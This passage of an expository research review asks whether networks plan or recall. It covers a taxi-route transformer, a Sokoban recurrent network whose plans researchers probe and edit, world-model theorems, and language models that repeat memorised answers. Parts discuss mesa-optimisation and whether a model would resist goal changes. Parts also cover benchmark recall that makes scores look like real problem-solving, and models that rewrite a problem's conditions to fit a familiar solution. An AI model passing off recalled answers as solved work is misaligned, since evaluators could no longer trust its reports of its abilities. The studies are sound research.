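A smaller network trained on random walks went through a similar stage. After 1,500 of its 300,000 training updates, the error in steering its compass was already down to 25°, but it arrived on only 4% of detour rides. By the end of training, the error was 18° and it arrived on 77% of detour rides. The share of intersections that the researchers could read reliably rose from 9% to almost 100% over the same period. Most of the network's ability to recover from detours therefore developed after its sense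 of direction, along with its ability to keep track of position.

### How much of the rerouting is memory

The random-walk network's perfect score on random detours is also weak evidence that it could cope with anything unfamiliar, because detours are not really new to it. In the shortest-path data, a given corner and destination are nearly always followed by the same move. No shortest path would normally go two blocks east and then straight back west, so one forced turn puts the text outside anything that the network trained on shortest paths has seen. Random walks contain such reversals all the time. A random detour is a legal move picked at random, which is how the researchers generated every move in the random-walk data, so a route with 10% of its moves replaced still looks like an ordinary training route.

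The random-walk set is about 40 times as large as the shortest-path set, but the noisy shortest paths help to rule out the idea that the amount of data matters more than its kind. The network trained on them was as big as the random-walk network and trained on about 8.4 billion tokens over five passes through its data, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk network. It did no better under detours than the network trained on plain shortest paths. Fifty versions of the traffic give many different routes, but all of them are efficient.

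Vafa and colleagues saw the same pattern in the board game Othello. They tested one network trained on championship games, which cover only a narrow part of what can happen on the board, and another trained on computer-generated games. When they replaced 10% of the moves with random legal moves, the championship-trained network completed a legal game 5% of the time and the other network 97% of the time.

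It may seem odd that random walks should produce a compass at all. The reason is that the network sees where each walk ended. Suppose a corner has two exits, and a random walk goes on to end at the pier 3% of the time after the eastern exit and 1% of the time after the western one. (The numbers are invented.) The walk takes either exit with probability 0.5. If we know that it did end at the pier, the probability that it went east is

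0.5 × 0.03 / (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.75.

Anything that predicts such walks well must therefore favour moves that lead towards the stated destination. In the detour test the network always outputs its most probable move, so this preference produces steady travel towards the destination. This does not require a demonstrator with a goal, so imitation of someone else's goals cannot explain the network's behaviour.

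The network cannot have memorised whole routes. With two exits at each corner, there are about a trillion possible routes of 40 moves from a single starting point, and the training set has only 91 million routes in total. Memorising one good move for each combination of position and destination would require a table of only 4,580², or about 21 million, entries. The 4.7 billion training tokens provide more than 200 for each entry on average. The split between training and test data does not rule out such a table. The researchers excluded training routes that ran from the origin to the destination of any tested pair, but a training route that started elsewhere could still pass through that origin on its way to that destination.

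However, the spread around that average is very uneven. Half of ordinary random-walk rides start within about nine moves of their destination, so nearby combinations are common in the data and distant ones are rare. Beckmann and colleagues gave the network trips with a median distance of 32 moves, where a table built from experience would have few entries, and it still reached the destination on 81% of them. The interventions are even stronger evidence against a table, because a table with a separate entry for each combination would give no reason to expect their results. One compass serves all destinations, and turning it changes the taxi's course even though the prompt stays the same. Removing it does the most damage on long trips and leaves the moves legal.

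So the network has memorised the city, as a taxi driver does, and navigates within it. Its navigation is fairly simple. The compass gives a bearing, not a route, and Beckmann and colleagues do not report finding any process that compares whole routes in advance. The navigation is also reliable only in the kinds of situation that training covered. On the long trips, 5% of situations had at least 60 moves completed and 20 remaining, but these accounted for 57% of the rides that left the street map. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in ordinary held-out rides.

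The test program also helps the taxi reach its destination. It can only force moves that leave the destination reachable within the 100-move limit. As the limit approaches, fewer moves qualify, and more of those lead back towards the destination. In the adversarial rides, the taxi's median distance from its destination grew to about 30 moves by the sixtieth move and then shrank, partly because of this rule. This help is clearly not enough by itself, since the shortest-path networks also had it and failed almost every time.

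### Training the network to predict its own next state

Better training might strengthen the weak position signal without any new data. A transformer can look back over its whole text at every step, so ordinary next-token training puts little pressure on it to keep a compact running summary of the situation. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add such pressure. Their method trains a small second network alongside the transformer. This helper receives the transformer's current hidden state (the list of numbers at its final layer) and the next token, and has to predict the next hidden state. In simplified form, the quantity that training minimises is

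next-token error + λ × (difference between the predicted and the actual next hidden state),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The full method adds another term, which compares the token predictions that follow from the two states, and in the taxi experiment it makes the helper predict up to eight steps ahead. For a taxi the idea is natural, because where the taxi is after going east depends only on where it was before and on the word "east". The authors prove that if both predictions were perfect, the hidden state would contain everything in the earlier text that helps to predict the rest. They discard the helper after training.

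Teoh and colleagues trained on the random walks and tested with random detours at 75% of moves. The network trained only on next tokens produced valid routes 85% of the time, and the one trained with next-latent prediction 95%. A network trained to predict several future tokens at once also reached 95%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 74% that Vafa and colleagues reported. Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one and used a narrower network, which had the same 48 layers but passed 384 numbers through them at each step instead of 1,600. They also tested only destinations up to 50 moves away, half the original limit. Any of these changes could account for part of the difference between 74% and 85%.

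The ten-point gain from next-latent prediction was much smaller under adversarial detours. Beckmann and colleagues tested the same two kinds of network and got 77.5% arrivals with ordinary training and 78.5% with next-latent prediction. The improvement was clearer inside the network, where the correct next intersection was readable for 95% of legal moves, compared with 82% under ordinary training. On long trips, a wrong intersection had the strongest feature in 0.24% of steps, compared with 0.56%. The extra objective seems to have made the map and the tracking of position more accurate, but that hardly helped when a program kept pushing the taxi into the kinds of situations missing from the data.

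The shortest-path data are a harder test because they leave a much larger gap in coverage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a network on them to predict up to eight tokens ahead, and added a penalty that tied these predictions to the hidden states the network reached later in the route. With detours at 1% of moves, the share of valid routes rose from 69% to 73%. In the original experiment, a network trained on random walks with the plain next-token objective scored 99% at that rate. A different objective can help a network learn more from the routes in the data, but it cannot easily make up for the missing ones. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding training rides that are already long and still far from their destination. If coverage is what limits the random-walk network, those rides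 should improve its results under adversarial detours far more than next-latent prediction did.

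## A Sokoban network that plans, and the limits of memorised responses

A rough sense of direction is very useful for a taxi in Manhattan, where a wrong turn adds only a few blocks. It is much less useful in the puzzle game Sokoban. The player has to push boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there permanently. Researchers examined the internals of a network that learned this game from rewards alone, and found that it works out routes for the boxes in advance.

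### Three ways to get past a block

A system can respond well to a blocked path without planning. It may have a *stored response* to that exact situation, such as "in this room, with this door shut, go left". Or it may follow a *local rule*, such as "if the way ahead is shut, try the next door", which depends only on what is nearby and doesn't represent the goal. A system that plans would instead *search*, working out where different moves would lead and choosing one that leads to the goal. The taxi network falls between a local rule and a search, because its compass represents the destination but it doesn't seem to compare routes.

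Counting can rule out stored responses. Suppose a building has 50 passages, and each can be open or shut. The number of possible layouts is

2^50 = 1,125,899,906,842,624,

or about 10^15. A network that trained on a million new layouts every second would need almost 36 years to get through them. Storing a single bit for each layout would take about 140 terabytes. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* has 1.29 million weights, which fit into about 5 megabytes. If a network of that size finds its way through almost any layout picked at random, it can't have memorised them one by one.

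A local rule might still be enough. Suppose the passages come in 25 successive pairs, and either passage of a pair leads to the next pair. The rule "go left, or right if left is shut" works in all 3^25 (about 850 billion) layouts that have a way through. Now suppose one left-hand passage leads to a cellar and locks behind anyone who enters. The rule then fails in half of the layouts that still have a way through, because it leads into the cellar whenever that passage is open.

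A programmer could patch the rule with an exception for the cellar. So a test that can tell a rule from a search needs traps that differ from level to level and depend on distant parts of the layout, as many Sokoban traps do.

### The network and its training

Guez and colleagues introduced this type of network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. They trained it with *model-free* reinforcement learning, giving it neither a model of the game's rules nor a procedure for looking ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues followed this method closely. Their network gained 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. It trained on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight floor.

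The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each of three layers. Before each move, the network updates all the layers three times, in rounds called ticks. An update at one square depends mostly on that square and its neighbours, so detailed information needs several ticks to cross the board. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

Guez and colleagues found that the network solved more levels when they made it stand still for a few moves at the start. That looks like planning, but a complicated set of learned habits could conceivably produce the same effect.

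### Reading and editing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the network's memory. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction in which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never.

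Each probe read only the 32 numbers at one square, yet it did far better than a similar probe that read the board directly. Letting it also read the neighbouring squares hardly helped. With only 160 adjustable numbers, a probe is unlikely to be solving the puzzle itself. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and often showed a full solution early in the level. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that a similar probe could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy.

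Bush and colleagues edited these paths to test whether the network uses them. They built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of about the same size. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, for each layer they edited.

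| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe patterns | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's path, random patterns | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, probe patterns | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, though their success varied greatly between patterns. The probe patterns were much more reliable, which is good evidence that the decoded paths guide the agent's moves.

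The researchers repeated the "never" edit at every move, so this experiment doesn't show what the network would do once the edits stopped. Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that when they stopped forcing a worse plan on their network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. The network appears to have rerouted around their interference. But they had edited only one square at a time, and the rest of the memory still held contradictory information, so the network may have partly gone back to a plan it had never lost.

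They also tried edits on difficult standard levels. When they picked a new direction for a box, the agent pushed it that way in 49% of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 83% of cases. The network tended not to follow an edit that would obviously trap a box, for example by pushing it against a wall it would later have to leave.

### When a route fails

Bush and colleagues show several levels in which the first route in memory could not have worked. In one, the route took a box down into a corridor and then sideways to a target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could not have got round it to push it sideways. Over the next few ticks, that part of the plan disappeared and a longer route outside the corridor replaced it.

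They also ran a test similar to James's test with the wall. After the agent's first move, they added a wall across the route the network had planned for a box. In all five examples they show, the network formed a new route around the wall.

Walls did not appear mid-level during training, so the event was new to the network. The resulting board was still an ordinary Sokoban level, and a policy that chose each move from the current board alone would have had no trouble with it. The new difficulty was that the network's memory still held a plan that no longer worked, and the network had to discard it.

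When the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to that route in three examples and kept its old plan in the other two. They suggest that it treats some routes as complete and stops searching for better ones. That would explain why it responds differently when a wall is added, since a new wall blocks the old route while a new opening leaves it usable. The tests used only a few handmade levels, so they show that the network can replan but not how often it does.

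### What the network does with more time

If the network searches, more time should help it most where the important consequences are far away. Bush and colleagues tested this with a trap much like the cellar. The agent starts next to a box, which it can push straight onto a target at the mouth of a corridor. But this seals the corridor, which has another box and target at its far end. The agent should push the first box out of the way instead.

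The researchers made versions with corridors of different lengths and let the network run for a few moves' worth of time before the agent could act. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any extra time. To do as well, it needed two moves' worth of extra time with a corridor of 10 squares and three with one of 14. During the extra time, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and when it reached the entrance, the plan for the first box changed.

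The network needed longer for longer corridors, as a search that spreads a few squares at a time would. A stored response would not explain this, because looking up an answer takes no longer when the corridor is longer. Nor would a rule that depends only on the squares near the agent, because it would give the same answer for every length.

The benefit is smaller on ordinary levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that six extra moves at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%. On most of the levels that the network solved only with extra time, it would otherwise have pushed its first box too early.

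The agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles start within the first five moves, and they tend to occur when the plan is still poor. The plan then improves faster than it does at comparable moments in other levels. When the researchers gave the network six extra moves at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of moves standing still, the agent then followed the same course for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels.

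So most of this pacing seems to give the network time to plan. Someone who watched only the agent's moves might well conclude that it had lost track of what it was doing. The network also walks in circles when a level has become impossible, until time runs out, and nobody could tell from a short clip which of the two was happening.

### How it builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced this planning to particular parts of the network. Each of the 32 numbers at a square belongs to a *channel*, which holds one number for every square on the board. The researchers found that many channels, which they call *path channels*, each stand for a direction of movement. For example, a high value in a "box down" channel at some square means the agent will push a box down from there.

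The network builds a route in roughly the following steps:

1. It marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Learned patterns of weights extend these pieces by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They prefer to continue in a straight line and turn mainly when they can't.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase its last few squares, which lets another route take over.
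4. Where two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other, and the one with the stronger signal wins.

To check that these channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what the channels had carried over from earlier, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current board. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the success rate by 58%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41%, while erasing the 37 channels that are not path channels lowered it by 11%. The network therefore depends on the plan it has built up over previous moves. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four other networks that they trained from different random starting points.

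Whether this counts as search is less clear. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search in a strict sense, which would require it to generate several plans, predict how good each would be and pick the best. They had found no representation of a plan's value, and the extra time a level needed did not match the work a standard search program had to do on it. Their 2025 study did find competing routes and a crude way of choosing between them. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because it connects first, and the researchers could exploit this to make the network take the longer one.

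I think "search" is still a fair name, in the loose sense of looking ahead to consequences. Each step of the extension applies a local rule, but repeating it brings information about a distant target to the square where the agent decides. The extension also partly follows the rules of the game, since it places the next piece of path where a push would send the box and stops at walls. The network does not seem to compare complete plans carefully.

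This way of planning also works to some extent in situations not seen in training. Bush and colleagues found that their network planned sensible routes on boards with five or six boxes, and on boards with the agent removed. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their network to larger boards and tested it on simple zigzag paths. It solved every path up to 15 squares across but failed at 16 and above, however much time it had.

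A follow-up, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), applied the probes to four larger recurrent networks with between one and eight layers. The shallower networks seemed to plan less in each update but to continue planning over the following moves, and they caught up with the deeper ones early enough to solve nearly as many levels. This kind of planning therefore doesn't depend on Guez and colleagues' exact design, though all of these networks have a memory laid out like the board, which suits the game unusually well.

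Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) argue that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. This seems right for the duration of a level. The network represents the targets, builds routes from them and replaces a route that fails, so its reroutes around new walls are not false positives. But the goal is narrow, and nothing in these studies suggests that the network pursues anything beyond getting the current level's boxes onto targets.

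### What success at many goals requires

Few systems will ever get this much scrutiny. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent's performance is sometimes enough to show that the agent contains a model of its environment.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent always sees the current state and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher in the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

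The agent is a policy that receives a goal, along with the history so far, and returns an action. It doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe this policy's choices for different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

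|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For example, if an action works half the time and an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 101, the error is at most √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.07. The same bound holds for an agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate, if it does so up to depth 901.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.01, the first agent's bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. The agent might therefore contain no information about whether that outcome can happen.

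The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and the agent must go back and push it ten times. It succeeds if the door opens at most r times or if it opens more than r times, depending on which outcome it commits to with its first action. At r = 6, "more than 6" has a probability of about 65%, so a perfect agent bets on that. At r = 7, "at most 7" has a probability of about 62%, so the agent switches. Switching at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 70%. More pushes make the estimate finer, and an imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late, which is why δ appears in the bound.

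Agents whose goals all have to be achieved immediately after the first action are an exception. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It would choose the same door whether the two doors open with probabilities of 90% and 60% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals gives no useful bound on the probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

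*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or can't see the whole state. The theorem covers agents that act randomly only if they achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, because otherwise an agent could answer every bet by flipping a coin. The paper also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough for the theorem to hold for agents that don't act randomly.

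### Why a world model is not a persistent goal

The theorem holds for any policy that performs well enough, including a gigantic table of stored responses, so it doesn't rule out memorisation. It does show that stored responses can't succeed across all these goals unless together they contain the probabilities of what each action does. But a table of detours to a single destination could work perfectly and contain very little about the rest of the environment.

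Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. The goals in the proof demand less planning than one might expect. Cifuentes points out that they have no deadline, so an agent can move mostly at random after its first action and still reach the right state eventually. The agent only needs to reason about its initial bet. It could be excellent at these bets and still be slow to find its way round a wall.

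The varying-means test also changes the environment by blocking a route to the same goal, whereas the theorem is about agents given different goals in a fixed environment. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved a theorem closer to the test, which is that agents that still do well after many kinds of change to their environment must have learned a causal model. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* gives the intuition that an agent can keep control of an outcome through such changes only if it has learned what influences that outcome, and what influences those influences in turn. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

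Neither kind of knowledge amounts to a goal. In the theorem, the goal is an input to the policy, which has to perform well whichever goal it receives. Similarly, a satnav contains a map and finds another route when a road is closed, but it switches to a new destination as soon as the driver enters one. A good model helps a system get round obstacles to whatever goal it has been given, but doesn't show whether the system would resist a change of goal or pursue anything without being given one.

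The theorem does not cover the Sokoban network, because a box in a corner can never come out, so some states cannot be reached from others. The network is also less flexible than the theorem's agents. The board determines where the targets are, but training fixed what the network does with them, and no input specifies a different task.

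## Language models that repeat familiar workarounds

A language model gets its task from text, so the same weights can pursue a different goal with each prompt. If the model fetches the key to a locked door, it may do so to reach what is behind the door, or because keys and doors go together in the stories and games it learned from. Checking whether it still fetches the key when the door is removed helps distinguish these explanations.

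### A key without a door

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B in text mazes, where it moves to a goal square one step at a time. They first tested whether the model was heading for the goal. They rotated, mirrored and transposed 300 grids, and also swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's success or the quality of its moves, so it does not depend on a few particular layouts. The result is weaker evidence against a directional habit, such as a tendency to head downwards. If the original goals lay in all directions, such a habit would help in about as many rotated grids as it hurt, and the averages would hardly change.

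Their probes located the goal to within two squares on average, even in 15-by-15 grids. Errors in the decoded maps may explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong for the real grid, 58% would have been right for the decoded one, as if the model had moved sensibly toward a slightly wrong goal location. But the real grid predicted the model's moves better overall, so the decoded map is at best an imprecise copy of whatever the model uses.

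The researchers also tried an edit like the ones that worked on the taxi network. They made two versions of a grid, with the agent or the goal in different places, and copied the model's activity from one version into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once changed it, but that is close to giving the model the other grid. The experiment therefore doesn't identify any part of the model that represents the goal and controls the moves.

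When the door was gone, only about 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal. Of those, 75% went towards the useless key, though some would have done so by chance.

Another layout had two equally short paths to the goal, one of which ran over a useless key. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half expected if it had no preference between the paths. It may have favoured that path for some reason other than the key, though. The researchers ran the same grid without the key, but they report only that the model's path often differed, which can also happen between two runs of an identical grid. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce in about 100 runs of each.

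Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. Another possible cause is the prompt, which includes an explanation of how keys work, an example grid with a key and a door, and an instruction to fetch the key first if a door blocks the way. Running the same grids without those parts of the prompt, or with a meaningless symbol for the key, would help distinguish the two explanations.

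### The removed-obstacle test

The key experiment reverses the varying-means test by removing the obstacle that required a workaround and checking whether the system still uses the workaround. A system that fetches keys to reach the goal should stop when there is no door, but one that fetches them out of habit should continue.

The key agent acted partly from habit and partly in response to the door. It fetched the key in 100% of runs with a door and 17% of runs without one, a difference of 83 percentage points, so most of its key-fetching in the locked grids depended on the door. Someone who had watched only those grids could not have known this, because an agent acting purely from habit would also have fetched the key every time.

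Repeating a workaround after the obstacle has gone is poor evidence that a system has no goal. Picking up the key on the second path had no downside, and a sensible person might well take it in case there was a door ahead. A system with a goal may also fail to detect that the obstacle has gone, or may have stopped searching for a better option. The Sokoban network does plan, but it kept its old route in two of the five levels where researchers opened a shorter one.

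People also repeat familiar workarounds. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) describes the water-jug puzzles of the psychologists Luchins and Luchins, in which people who had learned a complicated method kept using it when a simple one would do. Suppose the jugs hold 23, 49 and 3 litres and the task is to measure out 20. Someone who has just solved several puzzles by filling the biggest jug and pouring off into the others may do so again (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20) and overlook that 23 − 3 = 20. This person is still trying to get 20 litres, and the method works, but they chose it out of habit.

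### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

Habit is more damaging when it leads to a wrong answer. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) created "unpuzzles" by changing a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious.

One puzzle starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting changes the difference between any two of the counts by either 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to match, two of the counts must reach zero together, so those counts must have differed by a multiple of 3 at the start. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons can never all match.

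The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it used a version of the divisibility argument, which wasn't needed, instead of pairing the chameleons off.

On 22 of the 97 unpuzzles, which are easy versions of existing puzzles, o1 gave almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle and got the answer wrong. All ten models that Malek and colleagues scored on the full set did worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 79% on the originals to 18% on the unpuzzles. The score of o3, which did best on the unpuzzles, fell from 88% to 74%.

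To check whether the models simply couldn't solve the easy problems, the researchers had 64 of those problems rewritten with the same logic in a different setting. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams when they meet. The table gives the share of correct answers on those 64 problems for four of the models.

| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Reworded unpuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
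| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model tested did better on the reworded version, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle caused some of the errors. It can't have been the only cause, since o1 still missed 41% of the reworded problems.

Models from the first half of 2026 show the same weakness when they answer without extended reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and an altered copy of each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered copy, he rides out on Monday, so the story makes sense without a trick. The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered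 ones. A hundred people who took the same test did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5% on those and 50.5% on the real ones.

Fascendini and colleagues tested whether models fail on altered riddles partly because they remember the originals. They showed each model the first 40% of every riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the *less* likely it was to solve the altered copy. Specific recall must therefore be part of the explanation, because a general tendency to treat anything phrased like a riddle as a riddle would not produce that pattern. The models varied a lot in how much worse they did on the altered copies. Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance dropped the least, while Claude Opus 4.6's was among those that dropped the most.

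Malek and colleagues found that reasoning models did better on unpuzzles, but reasoning does not always prevent this error. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a reasoning model that was given a problem about a permanently infertile pair of rabbits. It reinterpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and worked out the Fibonacci sequence of rabbit births. Another model was told that a problem was not the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and treated the statement as a typo. Both models registered the change, but then put the original obstacle back so that the familiar solution would apply.

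Jang and colleagues also compared two related models on altered competition problems, counting only answers whose reasoning recognized the changed condition. The ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got 59% right, and the reasoning model, QwQ-32B, got 49%. The margins of error overlap, though the ordinary model also did better on a second set of problems. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports performance losses of more than 50% on elementary problems in Chinese after subtle changes to the conditions. Neither extra instructions nor worked examples fixed these losses, so telling a model to be careful may not help much.

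### Software fixes that were public before training

Programming tests raise the same problem in a setting where models regularly fail and try again. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a description of a real bug and the code from before it was fixed, and hidden tests check the model's code. The original fixes are public, as are many discussions of them, so models have probably seen some of the answers.

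Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested models for recall by withholding information needed to work out the answer. They provided only the project's name and the bug description, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file in 76% of all tasks and in 70% of those whose descriptions don't reveal the file. On comparable bugs, it scored 50% for mostly newer reports from the same projects and 47% for reports from other popular projects.

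Someone who knows a project well can often guess the right file, which may account for much of the 47%. The additional 23 points suggest memory of the particular tasks, but they may also partly reflect clearer writing, because the reviewers who picked the 500 tasks excluded those with vague descriptions.

The exact wording of a repair is harder to guess. Liang and colleagues gave models only the lines of code before a repair, with no mention of a bug, and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one of the repaired passages exactly in 31.6% of the tasks. A few of those passages may be so short or conventional that any good programmer would write them the same way, but that probably doesn't explain exact matches in nearly a third of the tasks.

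OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives recall as one of two reasons for dropping the benchmark. The company had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't leaked too much of the answer. All three models reproduced some repairs or task descriptions in close detail, and Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID. These examples show that recall happens, but not how often it decides whether a model passes.

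The other reason was faulty tests, one of which turned out to be a good way to detect recall. In a task from Django, a web framework, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a guess that such a parameter had been added around version 4.1 or 4.2. The model could hardly have worked that out from the bug. OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less recall. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of those tasks were also broken.

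### When a recalled fix looks like a recovery

An agent working on that Django task might try an obvious change, run a test and see an error, then write a second version with `edit_only` in it that passes every test. The log would look like a clear case of rerouting, in which the agent understood an obstacle and found another way, even if the model had recalled the second version from memory. In that case, the error may only have prompted the recall, and the model might have written the same code first on another run.

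The failure itself could also come from the training data. OpenAI notes that open-source fixes often emerge from long exchanges between a project's maintainers and contributors. A model trained on such an exchange could reproduce the first attempt, the objection and the second attempt in order. None of these studies traced a particular recovery to such an exchange, so it is unclear how often this happens.

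Researchers can test how much agents rely on recall by disguising the code. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the names throughout each project, shuffled the order of functions and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did. They also reworded the bug report. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and the other three models' rates fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 points. The largest drop came from a test on 300 tasks that the researchers chose because models remembered them best. Changing the names accounted for most of the drop in performance, while rewording the report had almost no effect.

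To check whether disguised code is simply harder to work with, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which is too few to rule out a modest effect. The number of actions is stronger evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the results. The disguise made the agent take 76% more actions on the old tasks but only 8% more on the new ones, as expected if it mainly removed a shortcut that the new tasks never offered.

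### Recall in the service of a goal

A model that recalls a fix could still be using it to achieve the goal in the prompt. Similarly, a plumber who remembers how she repaired the same boiler last year doesn't need to find the fault again, but her repair is still goal-directed because she wants the heating to work.

The disguise experiment gives this reply some support, because it amounts to a varying-means test that blocks recall. With the code disguised, GPT-5.4-mini still solved about three quarters as many tasks as before, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash more than nine tenths as many. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the familiar code and 217 with the disguised code, where it searched the files and set up a small reproduction of the bug before arriving at the same repair. It may eventually have recognised the bug, since the bug's logic had not changed, but it still did much more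 work to reach the repair without the familiar names.

In the riddles, by contrast, recall seems to have replaced the goal of the task. The prompt asked the models to answer the question as written, but they often answered the famous question instead.

A goal-directed system should drop a remembered solution when it no longer serves the goal. Researchers could test this in code by giving an agent the original bug report and a project in which the bug is already fixed. An agent that is trying to get the software working should run it, find nothing wrong and leave it alone, while an agent that is only reciting will tend to write the well-known repair again. Researchers could also keep the familiar code and change the report to ask for different behaviour, or alter the project so that the published repair no longer works. If the agent tries the published repair, sees it fail and then writes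 one that appears nowhere in its training data, recall can't explain the second attempt.

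## Chess networks and robots that copy goal-directed experts

A network trained by imitation learning can reproduce an expert's ways of getting around obstacles, because it learns to predict what the expert would do next. If it trains on recordings of a person who picks up a cup again whenever it slips, a robot running the network will tend to pick up a cup it drops. In chess and robotics, unlike with public code, researchers know who the expert was and can choose which examples of the expert getting around obstacles to include in the training data.

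### A chess network trained on a search engine's judgements

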